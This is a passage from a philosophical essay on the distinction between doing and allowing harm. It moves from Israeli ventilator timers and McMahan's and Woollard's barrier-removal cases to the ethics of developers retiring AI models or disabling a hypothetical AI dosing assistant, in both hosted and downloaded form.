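Some critics suspect that the timer is a trick for doing what the doctor believes to be wrong. Ravitsky answers with a comparison to tainted evidence. Convicting a guilty person may be the right result, but a court should not use tainted evidence to do it, and it is not dishonest to look for a proper way to convict. This is a good answer for people who object only to the procedure, but it offers little to a patient who sees nothing wrong with switching off the machine and wants it done. *End-of-Life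 Care in Israel*, an article in the Israel Law Review, argues that the law's "culturally unique legal artifices" conceal restrictions on patients' rights.

Early accounts, such as The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset passes euthanasia bill* (2005), described a timer that ran for 24 hours, with a red light or alarm after 12. A health ministry committee later chose much longer periods. Its chairman, Mordechai Halperin (2008), described the design in a Hebrew article on turning ventilation into a cyclical treatment. The first period would last one to three months, so that patients could get used to the ventilator before deciding whether to continue. Staff could then extend it by a week, half a year or the length of the first period.

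The system would warn staff one or two weeks before the timer ran out, so that they could hold a proper discussion, and again 24 hours before in case they had not. A third warning two hours before would leave time to prevent the disconnection. An alarm would sound at the cut-off, and staff could silence it only after checking that someone had approved letting the time run out. The committee also wanted a psychiatrist to approve any decision that meant the patient's death.

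Even then, the ventilator would only drop from full ventilation to a low level of pressure support, enough to offset the extra effort of breathing through its tubes, so that the equipment itself did not hasten death.

The first clinical trial was to include only people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, who needed a ventilator but would accept one only if they could later come off it.

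Development was slow. About eight years after the law passed, Siegel-Itzkovich reported in *Timer to turn off patient ventilators in hospitals being tested* that the ministry had set aside 50,000 shekels for each of ten timers for government hospitals. Charles Sprung, the intensive care doctor who had volunteered to test them, said that the timers had had persistent technical problems and that he could not predict when they would be ready. He planned to test them first on mannequins and on patients whose ventilators the timer would not actually turn off. Using a timer to disconnect a patient would require separate approval.

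In March 2015 Barilan wrote that the ethics board of Hadassah Hospital in Jerusalem had just approved a pilot study. There appears to be no published account of a timer ending a patient's ventilation. When a commission drew up an *Israeli Position Paper* on rationing during the COVID-19 pandemic, its members still split roughly equally over whether doctors could take a patient with a slim chance of survival off a ventilator.

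### Does the machine decide?

Barilan, who teaches at Tel Aviv University's medical school, thinks the line between withholding and withdrawing depends heavily on how engineers happened to build the equipment. In some early forms of artificial respiration, assistants pumped air into the patient's lungs from a bag, and medical teams still ventilate by hand in disasters when they lack machines or electricity. Each squeeze is a deliberate act, so an assistant can stop ventilation just by not squeezing again, but if a motor does the pumping, somebody has to turn it off.

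Hospitals already had a cyclical ventilator. The portable ventilators that staff use to move patients between rooms run on the pressure in an oxygen tank, which somebody has to change, and a patient could refuse the next tank. Barilan notes that the committee, which included experienced clinicians, never discussed this option. He guesses that its members saw portable ventilators as life-saving equipment, and that adding a timer to a safe machine felt more acceptable than switching off the alarms on an existing one.

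He traces the design of modern ventilators to their first users, polio patients and people under anaesthetic, for whom an accidental stop would have been a disaster. He suggests that if doctors had first used ventilators to comfort the dying, they would have seen the lack of an easy way to stop them as a serious flaw.

Andrew McGee, who co-wrote the last-ventilator argument, also uses the example of the hand-held bag. Gilbar and Karako-Eyal (2017) report in *Making Decisions About Artificial Ventilation at the End of Life* that he considers not re-inflating the bag to be strictly withholding, and says that a machine doing the same job makes no moral difference. Franklin Miller, Robert Truog and Dan Brock disagree about the machine. They say that if a patient depends on a ventilator, turning it off is what explains the death.

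These examples show that a machine's design can determine whether ending treatment takes an action, but not that it determines whether ending treatment is a withdrawal. An assistant who puts down the bag has withdrawn help by inaction, much like the man who stops refuelling his neighbour's furnace. A doctor who lets the timer run out has also withdrawn help, because the patient was on a ventilator on Monday and is off it on Tuesday, just as if the doctor had used the switch.

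Halperin's safeguards make letting the timer run out even more like switching the ventilator off. Staff would have had several warnings, a psychiatrist would have given approval and someone would have recorded the decision, so it could not happen through forgetfulness and would be at least as deliberate as flicking a switch.

Barilan also argues that allowing doctors to withhold treatment but not to withdraw it can shorten the lives the rule is meant to protect. He imagines an 85-year-old woman with heart failure who arrives at hospital unable to breathe properly, for the third time in a year. Last time it took a long struggle to get her off the ventilator. She might risk the ventilator again if she knew that doctors would disconnect her should things go badly, but if they were not allowed to, she might prefer to die at once.

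The timer partly solves this problem, and Halperin expected the trial to prolong the lives of ALS patients who might otherwise have refused a ventilator. But it adds a danger for other patients, because a ventilator on a timer stops unless someone keeps it going, whereas manufacturers try to make it almost impossible for a ventilator to stop by accident. Barilan suspects that lawmakers thought more about the few patients who wanted to be disconnected, because public debate had made their plight vivid. One option he suggests is to start everyone on an ordinary ventilator and move patients to one with a timer only if they ask.

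### Knowing when it will end

Ravitsky gives another defence of timers, which does not depend on whether letting one run out counts as an action. A set end point gives patients, relatives and staff time to talk. Doctors often have to connect a ventilator in an emergency, and without a timer the family may have to make an irreversible decision in a hurry.

That is a real advantage, but most of it comes from setting a date in advance, which doesn't require a timer. *Limiting life-sustaining treatment for very old ICU patients* describes an Israeli approach with no timer, in which doctors give a trial of full intensive care, reassess the patient and meet the family regularly to keep expectations realistic. If the law allowed it, a doctor could agree a date with the family and turn off the ventilator by hand on that day, and the family would have just as long to prepare.

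Knowing the date can also be a burden. Barilan imagines a patient with a child about to get married who would rather not keep deciding whether to reset the timer.

### AI access that expires

The developer of the dosing assistant could offer it to clinics as a one-year pilot. When the year ended, the assistant would stop answering without anyone changing a setting, and the developer could say that it had simply not offered a second year.

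This argument has some merit. A library that lends a book for three weeks does not take it away by refusing to renew the loan. The clinics accepted one year of help and received all of it, so a second year looks like a new offer, which the developer may withhold. The argument is strongest when the term matches the need, as when a clinic wants the assistant only for the year its pharmacist is on leave.

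People usually still need the help when the term ends. A nurse who consulted the assistant on the last day of the pilot will still have children to treat the next morning, but she will have to read doses off a printed table. She has lost help she was receiving, so the developer has withdrawn it. The end date gives her clinic fair warning, and the clinic can't complain of a broken promise. That removes much of what makes withdrawing help worse than never giving it, at least for a clinic that can prepare.

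The warning also has to be believable. Suppose instead that the clinic's licence has renewed automatically every year for five years, and in the third year the clinic gave up its telephone line. If the developer lets the licence lapse in the sixth year, the expiry date in the contract is a poor defence, because the clinic relied on the renewals much as the New York parents relied on the crossing guard. A licence can also lapse because someone missed an invoice, the kind of accident Halperin's alarms were meant to prevent.

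AI companies already publish retirement dates for their models. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 23 November 2026 the company notified developers using Claude Opus 4.5 that it would retire the model 60 days later, on 22 January 2027, and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as a replacement. Requests to Opus 4.5 will fail after that date.

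Anthropic gives only the earliest date it expects to retire a model that it still fully supports. That date was 15 October 2026 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the model was still active in early December. Customers can use these dates to see how long they can count on a model, but not when Anthropic will retire it.

Other companies give longer notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised versions, though a preview model may be retired with as little as two weeks' notice. Microsoft comes closest to a timer. When it launches a model, it sets a retirement date 18 months later, and after 12 months only existing customers can use the model.

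For those last six months, Microsoft withholds the model from new customers but still supplies it to existing users. OpenAI is doing something similar with its self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers train their own versions of a model. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, but active existing customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. A company that applied the equivalence test strictly would cut off both groups on the same day. The delay makes sense because only existing customers have systems to rebuild.

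Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new releases, so the last-ventilator argument has some force here. Most customers can switch to the replacement. But a clinic that used the old model for dosing questions would lose that help if the new one refused to answer them.

Notice may not reach the people who need it, either. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own service, and tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. A nurse whose clinic buys its software from another firm will hear only if that firm passes the message on. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* gives people who use its chatbot directly a general reminder that the company has deprecated most models about a year after release. That may do little for someone attached to a particular model, such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in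 2026 (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

Published dates help least when a developer restricts a system because it has become dangerous. OpenAI's minimum periods do not apply if safety requires a faster retirement, and Microsoft reserves the right to shorten notice in an emergency. If the dosing assistant's developer discovered that it sometimes recommended ten times the right dose, giving sixty days' notice would let those errors continue for sixty more days. The developer could still copy one feature of Halperin's design and reduce the help gradually instead of ending it at once. For instance, it could immediately stop the assistant from recommending doses and pay for a pharmacist's telephone line while the clinics made other arrangements.

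## The firefighter's safety net: when removing protection is killing

In the Bland case, Lord Goff compared a doctor who switches off a patient's life support with a malicious intruder who does the same. The patient dies of the same illness either way, yet many people would say that only the intruder has killed anyone. The philosopher Jeff McMahan tried to explain such judgements in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), concentrating on people who remove a barrier between someone and death.

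### The net, the respirator and the accountant

A person trapped at the top of a burning building jumps. A firefighter quickly puts a free-standing net underneath and leaves to do other work. The jumper's enemy then pulls the net away, and the jumper hits the ground and dies. McMahan thinks the enemy has killed the jumper.

In another version there is no enemy. As soon as the firefighter has set up the net, he notices that two more people have jumped from a window several yards away. He moves the net to catch them, and the first jumper dies. McMahan thinks the firefighter has let the first jumper die, although he took the net away just as the enemy did.

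A second pair of cases involves a respirator that is keeping a patient alive. In one, the patient's enemy sneaks into the hospital and switches it off. In the other, a doctor switches it off with official approval. McMahan again thinks the enemy kills and the doctor lets die.

He also describes a case in which you stop a donation before it is made. You have given your accountant full power of attorney, and because of a misunderstanding he is about to sign away 10 percent of your income to save people in a remote, impoverished village. You phone and tell him not to. Some of the villagers then die, but it would be odd to say that you killed them.

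On McMahan's view, removing a barrier merely allows harm if and only if the person removing it also provided it and it is either not yet operative or not self-sustaining, meaning that it needs more from its provider. Otherwise, removing it does harm.

The enemy does harm in both cases because he provided neither the net nor the respirator. The firefighter did provide the net, and it is self-sustaining because it stands up by itself. But it is not yet operative, because the jumper has not landed in it, so the firefighter only allows harm by moving it. The respirator is already operative, but it is not self-sustaining because it ties up the hospital's machine for as long as it runs. Your gift to the village is not yet operative, because it has not reached anyone.

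A provider can still do harm by removing protection that is both self-sustaining and operative. Suppose a man builds a flood wall above a village and moves away. The wall holds back the river for five years without upkeep, and then he returns and knocks it down. He built the wall, but on McMahan's test he does harm just as the enemy does, and that seems right. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard explains the thought behind the test. A provider who stops while still helping is not helping, but one who removes protection after people are safe without further help from the provider does them harm.

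An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on doing and allowing calls McMahan's test messy and somewhat ad hoc, and looks for a simpler principle. Suppose you write a cheque that could save a life and then tear it up. If we treat writing and tearing as one piece of behaviour, it amounts to never having written the cheque. If we look only at the tearing, it seems more like killing. Unlike McMahan's test, this approach considers the time between the two acts, which affects which way we see them. A developer that launched dosing answers on Monday and removed them on Tuesday did much the same as one that never launched them, but that is harder to say if the removal came two years later.

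The enemy and the firefighter also have very different motives, which may distort our judgement of what they do. Woollard therefore changes the story to keep the motive the same. A man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped in another burning building nearby. In one version he takes his own net from under the jumper, and in the other he takes the jumper's net. Woollard thinks the man only allows harm in the first version, which is permissible, but does harm in the second, which is wrong. So malice does not explain all of the difference between the original cases.

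Woollard's next case is harder for McMahan. The man removes his own net from under the jumper only because the heat might damage its expensive frame. Many people would call this murder, though not if he had refused to put the net there at all. Woollard thinks they are responding to a separate distinction, between acting and not acting. Another possibility is that people use "murder" for a death that someone could have prevented with a trivial sacrifice. On either explanation, removing protection can be appalling even when it merely allows harm.

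### Acting on the provider's behalf

If a second firefighter moves the net to catch the two others, he counts as a killer on a strict reading of the test, because he did not provide the net. McMahan avoids this result by arguing that one person can act on behalf of another, or that several can act as a team. Both firefighters are doing the same job for the same brigade, so it makes no difference which of them moves the net. Similarly, a doctor may switch off a respirator that a colleague switched on.

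McMahan makes an exception for a second firefighter who moves the net because he wants the first jumper dead. McMahan thinks this man acts on his own account and kills the jumper, even though he saves the other two just as a well-meaning colleague would. The Encyclopedia article objects that we should be able to tell doing from allowing without looking into anyone's mind. A simpler rule would ask whether the firefighter's job authorised the move. Under this rule, the malicious firefighter is a dreadful person but let the jumper die, because his job authorised him to save two people instead of one. The rule still separates him from the jumper's enemy, who had no authority to move the net.

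The rule about acting for others matters for software because companies act only through people and other firms. An engineer who switches off the dosing answers on the company's instructions acts for the provider, and so does a cloud firm that shuts down the servers at the developer's request. A sacked employee who deletes the assistant out of spite, or a hacker who knocks it offline, is like the enemy who removes the firefighter's net. A nurse who can't get an answer couldn't tell which of these had happened.

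### Four ways to classify a removed barrier

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts views on removing barriers to harm into four families. Quinn and Bennett count every such removal as doing harm, Quinn because the remover acts. For Bennett, a person does harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would not have led to it. Most of the things the firefighter could have done would have left the net in place, so moving it counts as doing harm. Foot and Samuel Rickless count all these removals as allowing harm. McMahan and Woollard count some as doing and some as allowing. Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put them in a third category.

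Rickless's case *Hospital* is a problem for the first family of accounts. A doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it, and the doctor unplugs the first to save them. Many philosophers think the doctor plainly lets the first patient die. If the doctor is instead doing harm, the case looks too much like pushing the boulder onto Charlie to save Alistair and Bryan, which seemed wrong. The problem is greater for Quinn, who believes that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Bennett's account gives no reason to think so, and he can say that the doctor does harm and is right to do it.

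Intensive care doctors may not find *Hospital* so clear. In the Oxfordshire survey, few would take West's bed and give it to East, who was much more likely to survive. The doctors might answer differently in *Hospital*, where five patients could be saved instead of one. But their reluctance suggests that philosophers should be careful about treating *Hospital* as settled.

*Gallows* is a problem for the second family. An innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever. The trapdoor was the barrier between the man and his death, so if removing a barrier always merely allows harm, the person who pulled the lever merely allowed him to die. Hardly anyone would accept that. Jonathan Schaffer adds that pulling the trigger of many guns works by removing a barrier to the firing of the bullet, so many shootings would also count as allowing harm.

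In *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm* (2011), Rickless counts a removal as enabling only if a threatening sequence of events already exists. He replies that in *Gallows* no such sequence existed until someone pulled the lever, so pulling it starts one. This seems sensible for the gallows but seems to conflict with his treatment of Quinn's example, in which a man stops refuelling his elderly neighbour's furnace. There Rickless finds an existing threat in the worsening weather and the neighbour's vulnerability to cold. If being vulnerable to cold is a threat already under way, it is hard to see why standing over a drop with a noose around one's neck is not.

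Rickless also has to explain why the enemy at the burning building seems to kill. He thinks the enemy's malice misleads us, and that a passer-by who moved the net from under one person to save five would only be allowing harm. Woollard's pair of cases about Violet counts against this, because the man has the same innocent motive in both versions and one version still looks much worse.

*Gallows* is also a problem for McMahan's test. If the trapdoor belongs to the hangman, then keeping it shut uses his property, so the protection may not be self-sustaining. The hangman would then be a provider who stops providing, and the test would count the hanging as letting die. In his 1993 article, McMahan also required that the provider not be responsible for the victim's need for protection. That requirement would make the hanging a killing if the hangman had tied the noose himself, but not if he had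 found the man already standing there.

Philosophers who favour a third category don't have to call the doctor in *Hospital* a killer, but in *Gallows* they must either say that hanging a man only enables his death or explain how a trapdoor differs from a net. There is some evidence that ordinary people recognise their category. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland used stories about a runaway cart. In one, the cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it, but John removes the rock and the cart injures Tom at the bottom of the hill. The paper reports two experiments that support treating such cases as enabling, and a third about who should compensate the victim. Participants treated enabling more like doing harm when the person was culpable, and more like allowing harm when the person was innocent.

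Those answers match the contrast between the enemy and the firefighter, but they also support Rickless's suspicion that blame is driving our reactions. The answers concern who should pay afterwards, and someone might owe compensation for a permissible act.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2015), in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, objects to the second family on different grounds. He argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it when people act on a reasonable belief that a barrier will stay in place. This also bears on McMahan. In the burning building, the person jumps before the net arrives. Suppose instead that the person sees a net already in place and jumps without waiting for the ladder, and the firefighter then moves the net to catch two others. The firefighter still provided the net, and it is still not yet operative, so the test gives the same result. But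 the person jumped because the net was there, and moving it seems harder to defend. Similarly, the clinics that gave up their telephone line to a pharmacist took a risk they would not have taken without the dosing assistant.

### Whether the test assumes its answer

McMahan returned to the subject in his book *The Ethics of Killing*. Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, accuse him of letting a moral judgement into his classification.

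If killing is harder to justify than letting die, we must be able to tell them apart without first deciding whether the act was wrong. Otherwise we would be saying that an act is wrong because it is killing, and that it is killing because it is wrong. McMahan agrees, and gives the example of a mother who doesn't feed her baby. He thinks that, strictly speaking, she lets the baby die, and that people say she killed the baby because they let their horror at her conduct affect the description.

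Persson and Savulescu think that McMahan makes the same mistake about aid. One might expect aid to be self-sustaining if it continues without anyone doing anything. Many machines would pass that test, since they run untouched for hours, so a doctor who turned off a working one would be killing the patient. McMahan avoids this by saying that aid is not self-sustaining if it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". Persson and Savulescu reply that resources that properly belong to someone are resources that the person may rightfully use. They suspect that McMahan classes these withdrawals as letting die because he already thinks they are permissible.

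Their own definition doesn't mention ownership. Roughly, you let something happen only if it would have happened anyway had you made no decision, for instance because you were unconscious. If a doctor had been unconscious, the ventilator would have kept running. So a doctor who turns it off causes the patient's death, whoever owns the machine, even though the patient dies of the disease. They apply the same reasoning to Bland, whose feeding tube would have stayed in place if nobody had decided to remove it.

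Persson and Savulescu also point to an odd consequence of McMahan's view, which he acknowledges. On this view, someone who breeds fish in his own aquarium and then takes them out lets them die, because he was providing the water, whereas someone who takes fish out of the sea kills them. Persson and Savulescu then imagine that one fish from the sea has slipped into the aquarium. On McMahan's view, if the owner empties the aquarium, he kills that fish but lets the others die.

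The charge of circularity is only partly right. McMahan's test does use a moral or legal notion, since whether something properly belongs to a person is not a purely physical fact. But a person can own something and still not be permitted to withdraw it in a particular case. The man who removes his net to protect its frame owns the net, so by McMahan's test he lets the jumper die, even though he acts wrongly. A test that counted only permissible withdrawals as letting die could not give that result. McMahan does assume that we know who owns what, so people who dispute that will also dispute his classifications.

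Persson and Savulescu have a stronger case when they say that removal changes the course of events. But Bronner (2018) argues in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient* that "killing" and "causing death" each have two senses, and that in one sense of each, a doctor who withdraws life support does neither. If so, the two sides may partly be using the same words differently. This is not enough to defend McMahan's view, because, according to the Encyclopedia, nobody has clearly defined the narrower sense of "causing."

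The aquarium is harder to dismiss. The owner seems to kill his fish partly because he is responsible for their needing the tank. McMahan's 1993 condition about responsibility for the victim's need would have dealt with that, but he later decided that the condition was not really necessary. On his later view, a person who infects someone, puts him on life support and then disconnects him has killed him by infecting him and merely let him die by disconnecting him. If the condition were restored, it would matter to any provider whose help makes people less able to manage without it, including a developer that had encouraged clinics to give up their pharmacist.

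Kamm's account avoids the argument about whether withdrawing aid counts as killing. She thinks letting someone die is often easier to justify than killing, partly because the victim loses only life that he would have had with the agent's help at that time. Some killings share this feature, and they are no harder to justify than letting die. So even if a doctor who turns off a ventilator causes death, as Persson and Savulescu say, he may not need a much stronger reason than a doctor who never started it.

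McMahan had doubts about how much the classification could matter. At the end of his article, in a passage reproduced on the web page *doing and allowing*, he considers someone who must either kill one person to save two or let the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how a person acts on a single occasion could matter more than an entire life that would be lost. This doubt concerns the doctrine of doing and allowing in general, so it would apply even if his test sorted every case correctly.

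Zhao (2026) argues in *Killing and letting die* that people are responsible for a death if their conduct came from their own capacity to respond to reasons and led to the death by a normal route. One way to check is to ask whether the death would still have happened as it did without the conduct. Without the firefighter's move, the first jumper would have lived, and the same is true of the enemy's move. Both are therefore responsible for the death, but only the firefighter has a good justification. On this view, a developer could not avoid responsibility for the harm to the deaf child in the clinic case merely by showing that it allowed the harm rather than caused it.

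### Hosted models and downloaded weights

McMahan's factors give different results depending on how the same AI model is supplied. Users of a hosted model send questions over the internet to computers that the developer runs or rents. Users of a downloaded model have a copy of its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds, and can run it on their own machines without the developer's involvement.

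Suppose the developer provides the dosing assistant as a hosted service, and every question uses computing power that the developer could use for something else. On McMahan's account, the assistant is not self-sustaining because it draws continuously on its provider's resources, so switching it off only allows harm. This is true even though the assistant is operative, has been catching errors for two years, and might run for weeks without an engineer touching it.

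Payment complicates this. If a clinic has paid for a year in advance and the developer switches the assistant off in March, the clinic can argue that the remaining nine months of computing belong to it. The developer would reply that it sold a service and still owns the computers, so it owes only a refund. The result of McMahan's test then depends on how we read the contract, which is awkward if the aim was to describe what the developer did before judging it.

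Now suppose the clinic downloaded the weights and runs the assistant on its own computer. The assistant is self-sustaining with respect to the developer, because it would go on answering if the developer went bankrupt. If the developer had built in a way to disable such copies and used it, the test would class this as doing harm, like the builder knocking down his flood wall, provided the copy was already operative.

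Developers often cannot reach a copy that someone else is running. They can remove the weights from their website or decline to release the next version, but the clinic keeps the copy it has. The developer is then withholding help from people who have no copy yet and from existing users who want an update. If the drug guidance changes and the old copy gives an outdated dose, the developer has failed to correct it but has not taken anything away. Some software falls in between, because it runs on the user's machine but is useless without a subscription to the developer's drug database.

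The word "operative" is also difficult to apply. The firefighter's net was not yet operative because the jumper had not landed in it. The assistant has been operative for the clinic for two years, but not yet for the child who will need gentamicin next Tuesday, since nobody has asked about that child's dose. This difference doesn't matter for a hosted model, which is not self-sustaining anyway, but it decides the case for a downloaded one. If the child is the one who counts, the developer that disabled the copy only allowed harm, and so would someone who removed nearly any safety device shortly before an accident. If a man gave his neighbour a smoke alarm, then sneaked in and took it back the night before a fire, it would be strange to excuse him because the alarm had not yet gone off. So it seems better to ask whether the clinic, rather than a particular patient, was already under the assistant's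 protection.

A developer can also design a system so that switching it off counts as allowing harm rather than doing it. It could sell the clinic software that runs entirely on the clinic's own computer but stops unless the developer's server approves it each morning. The assistant has no technical need for this approval, which uses almost no resources. But because the software now draws on the developer's resources every day, withholding the approval only allows harm on a literal reading of the test. This is like a firefighter adding a rope that he has to hold to a free-standing net. Barilan made a similar point about ventilators, whose engineering determines whether stopping them requires an action. The daily check may still have a good purpose, such as letting the developer stop a copy that has started to give dangerous doses. But it would be hard to justify a switch-off by pointing to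 a burden that the developer had created for itself.

The developer's power over hosted software can also protect the people who use it. If the assistant starts to recommend ten times the right dose, the developer can stop the hosted version within minutes. The developer of a downloaded model may only be able to publish a warning and hope that every clinic reads it. By McMahan's test, disabling a clinic's own copy needs the stronger justification, but an error that could kill a child would surely be enough.

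### How much invented cases can prove

The conclusion that a hosted switch-off merely allows harm depends on an analogy with firefighters and respirators. In *Fifty Years of Killing and Letting Die*, Räsänen and Häyry (2024) doubt that arguments of this kind can settle real questions. They mainly criticize Rachels. In his example, Smith and Jones both want a child dead, and Jones is plainly wrong to let him drown. Räsänen and Häyry accept that killing may be no worse than letting die when letting die is already wrong, but this tells us little about euthanasia, because many people think that letting a suffering patient die is permissible.

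They illustrate the point with lying. One mother tells her six-year-old that his drawing of a polar bear looks good when she thinks it looks like a three-legged dog. Another mother thinks the same of her son's drawing and stays silent. Neither seems to have behaved worse. But a doctor who tells a patient that drinking colloidal silver is safe seems worse than one who stays silent when the patient asks about it, even though silence is also wrong. So a pair of cases in which lying is no worse than silence does not show that lying is never worse.

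They also don't think that Woollard's boulder cases can settle the debate about euthanasia. In those cases, you may let Charlie die because you are saving two other people, which is not why doctors end a patient's life at the patient's request. Philosophers could adjust the story until every detail matched euthanasia, but it would then be a case of euthanasia, and people would disagree about it as much as before.

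The net differs from the dosing assistant in several ways that could matter. The net only protects people, while the assistant prevents some overdoses and may cause others. The firefighter can see who will die if he moves the net, but the developer knows only that some clinics will make more mistakes. The firefighter takes the net from one person to save two, whereas nobody else receives the dosing answers when the developer withdraws them. We could imagine a net that fails at random and protects unknown people in distant towns, but few of us would have reliable intuitions about it. Colombo thinks the distinction between doing and allowing is a useful rule of thumb for identifying who is especially responsible for a harm, but that it works less well in cases that are unusual or sketchily described, as this one would be.

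This is a good reason not to treat McMahan's test as a verdict on any real restriction. It is a weaker objection to using his cases to find facts we might otherwise overlook. Räsänen and Häyry themselves think philosophers can usefully check whether people's views are consistent. Someone who says a company may stop hosting a model whenever it likes, but must never disable a copy on a customer's computer, should be able to explain the difference. One possible answer is that the hosted model runs on the company's computers and the copy runs on the customer's, and the test at least makes that answer clear enough to argue about.

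## Whose protection is being removed

A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, and he will die unless he gets to hospital quickly. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped on the slope below, and a parked car in its path would stop it. Bob drives the car to hospital and survives, and the boulder kills Victor. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, thinks we can't tell whether Bob harmed Victor or merely allowed him to be harmed until we know whose car it was.

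If the car was Bob's, he only stopped his own property from protecting Victor, which amounts to refusing to help, but if it was Victor's, Bob did harm. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, adds that Bob may take his own car to save his life, even though Victor is using it as a shield, but may not take Victor's car to do so.

Woollard asks whether a barrier uses resources that belong to the person who removes it, whereas McMahan asks whether it is self-sustaining and operative. In her version of McMahan's story about the accountant and the poor village, your money sits in a bank account that pays its interest to the village every month, and the villagers have fed themselves with it for over a year. The payments need no effort from you, and they are already keeping people alive. Woollard still thinks that you would merely allow harm by stopping them,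 because the money is yours.

In her sense, a thing can belong to you even if you don't legally own it, as long as you have a special say over its current use for some reason other than needing it. If Bob had rented or borrowed the car from a neutral third person, it would count as his until he had to return it. The special say does not have to be absolute. Your car is still yours even if you ought to use it to drive a stranger with a heart attack to hospital.

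### How an absence becomes part of the harm

Woollard builds on Foot's idea that a harm is the end of a sequence of events. For Woollard, you do harm if some fact about your behaviour is part of the sequence, and you merely allow it if every relevant fact about your behaviour is a background condition. When the boulder rolls down the hill and kills Victor, the rolling is part of the sequence. The lack of a wall on the hillside is only a background condition, because it is a fact about what is not there.

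Bob merely allows harm when he drives his own car away, even though driving is an event and so might seem to be part of the sequence whoever owns the car. Woollard's reason is that the driving contributes to the death only by making the car absent. If the boulder had been too big for the car to stop, neither the car's absence nor Bob's driving would have mattered. So if the car's absence is a background condition, the driving must be one too.

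If the car is Victor's, its absence is more than a background condition, because Victor has lost protection of his own. Woollard calls this absence "relatively substantial", meaning that it is part of the sequence leading to one particular result. If plants grow where the car used to block the sun, its absence is only a background condition for their growth. She thinks the same reasoning explains why someone who removes Fred's parachute before he jumps does harm to him.

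This account makes the line between doing and allowing depend on who has a right to what, which some people will find suspicious. Persson and Savulescu made a similar complaint about McMahan. Woollard accepts the dependence and thinks it is appropriate, because she sees doing harm as a way of intruding on what belongs to someone else. She cites McMahan's example of a man who will be disfigured unless he has an expensive operation. He grabs your wallet, which contains enough cash to pay for it, and you chase him and take it back. You have merely allowed his disfigurement, but if the wallet had been his, you would have done him harm. Her reply is convincing when everyone agrees whose wallet it is, but it helps less when a developer and a clinic disagree about who has a right to the dosing answers.

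A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Woollard's later book questions her claim that an absence can also be part of the sequence if it is contrary to what people normally take for granted, as when a killer removes the oxygen from a room. The reviewer imagines an astronaut, Paul, trapped in a cave on Mars with an empty oxygen tank. The cave happens to contain breathable air, which only his enemy Peter knows about, and Peter sucks it out. Nobody takes oxygen on Mars for granted, yet Peter clearly seems to do harm. Woollard might answer that the air Paul was breathing had become his to use. If so, a person can gain a claim to something by using it, without buying it or being promised it, as long as they take it from nobody else.

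For the dosing assistant, Woollard's account gives much the same results as McMahan's, both for a hosted version and for a clinic's own copy. But her account avoids the question of whether the copy was already operative for a child whose dose nobody had yet looked up. The copy belongs to the clinic and not to the injured child, but Barry (2019) explains in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* that Woollard's account also covers a barrier that a victim is free to use because a third party, in this case the clinic, allows it.

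### Rival accounts

Philosophers who treat removing barriers as a separate category disagree about what that category is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the person who removes them. On his view, Bob prevents Victor from being saved whichever car he takes, but taking Victor's is worse. Hanser and Woollard therefore describe Bob's action differently but reach similar moral conclusions.

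Timothy Hall calls the category "denials of resources" and argues that nobody has shown that such denials have anything important in common with failing to act. He also points out that the morality of a denial depends largely on who has a right to the resource, which is not true of ordinary cases of doing or allowing harm. If you push a boulder onto Victor, it hardly matters whose boulder it is. Hall thinks that the rule against ordinary harming comes from rights people have before there is any political system, and that the rules about denying resources do not. If he is right, a legislature could change whether it is wrong for a developer to cut off a clinic, but not whether it is wrong to push boulders onto people.

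Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call the category enabling harm. Woollard describes their three cases, in which a cart is on a hill and Bill is sitting at the bottom. In Push, Sue pushes the cart and it injures Bill. In Stay Back, the cart is already rolling, and Sue could put a rock in its way but doesn't. In Remove, Sue takes away a rock that would have stopped the rolling cart.

Barry and Øverland look for two features. One is a relevant action, meaning something Sue did that we mention when explaining how she contributed to the injury. The other is a complete causal process, which in simple cases is a transfer of energy and momentum from Sue to Bill. Push has both features and Stay Back has neither. Remove has a relevant action but no complete process, since no energy passes from Sue through the cart to Bill. If the rock had been holding the cart in place at the top of the hill,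 removing the rock would have released stored energy and Sue would have done harm.

Barry and Øverland think the moral difference lies in what they call giving rise to cost. A person gives rise to cost when their location, movements or agency results in harm to somebody. To test for this, Barry imagines the person absent from the scene. The victim can complain, "I would be doing just fine if you were not around", if they would then have been all right. People who do harm usually have more control over whether they give rise to cost than people who enable harm. Barry and Øverland conclude that we must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it.

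Woollard objects that taking Victor's car is much worse than taking Bob's, although neither involves a transfer of energy to Victor. Barry replies that both are cases of enabling harm and that one is worse because it violates Victor's property rights. He adds that giving up his own car would be a greater sacrifice for Bob, but that can't explain the difference when Bob will die without the car in either case. They agree about what Bob may do, so much of this dispute is about how to classify the two cases.

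Woollard also points out that it is odd to look for energy when a registrar marries a couple or a legislature enacts a law, although these events can be part of a sequence too. Switching off dosing answers is more like these events than like pushing a cart, so tracing the electricity would not settle a clinic's complaint.

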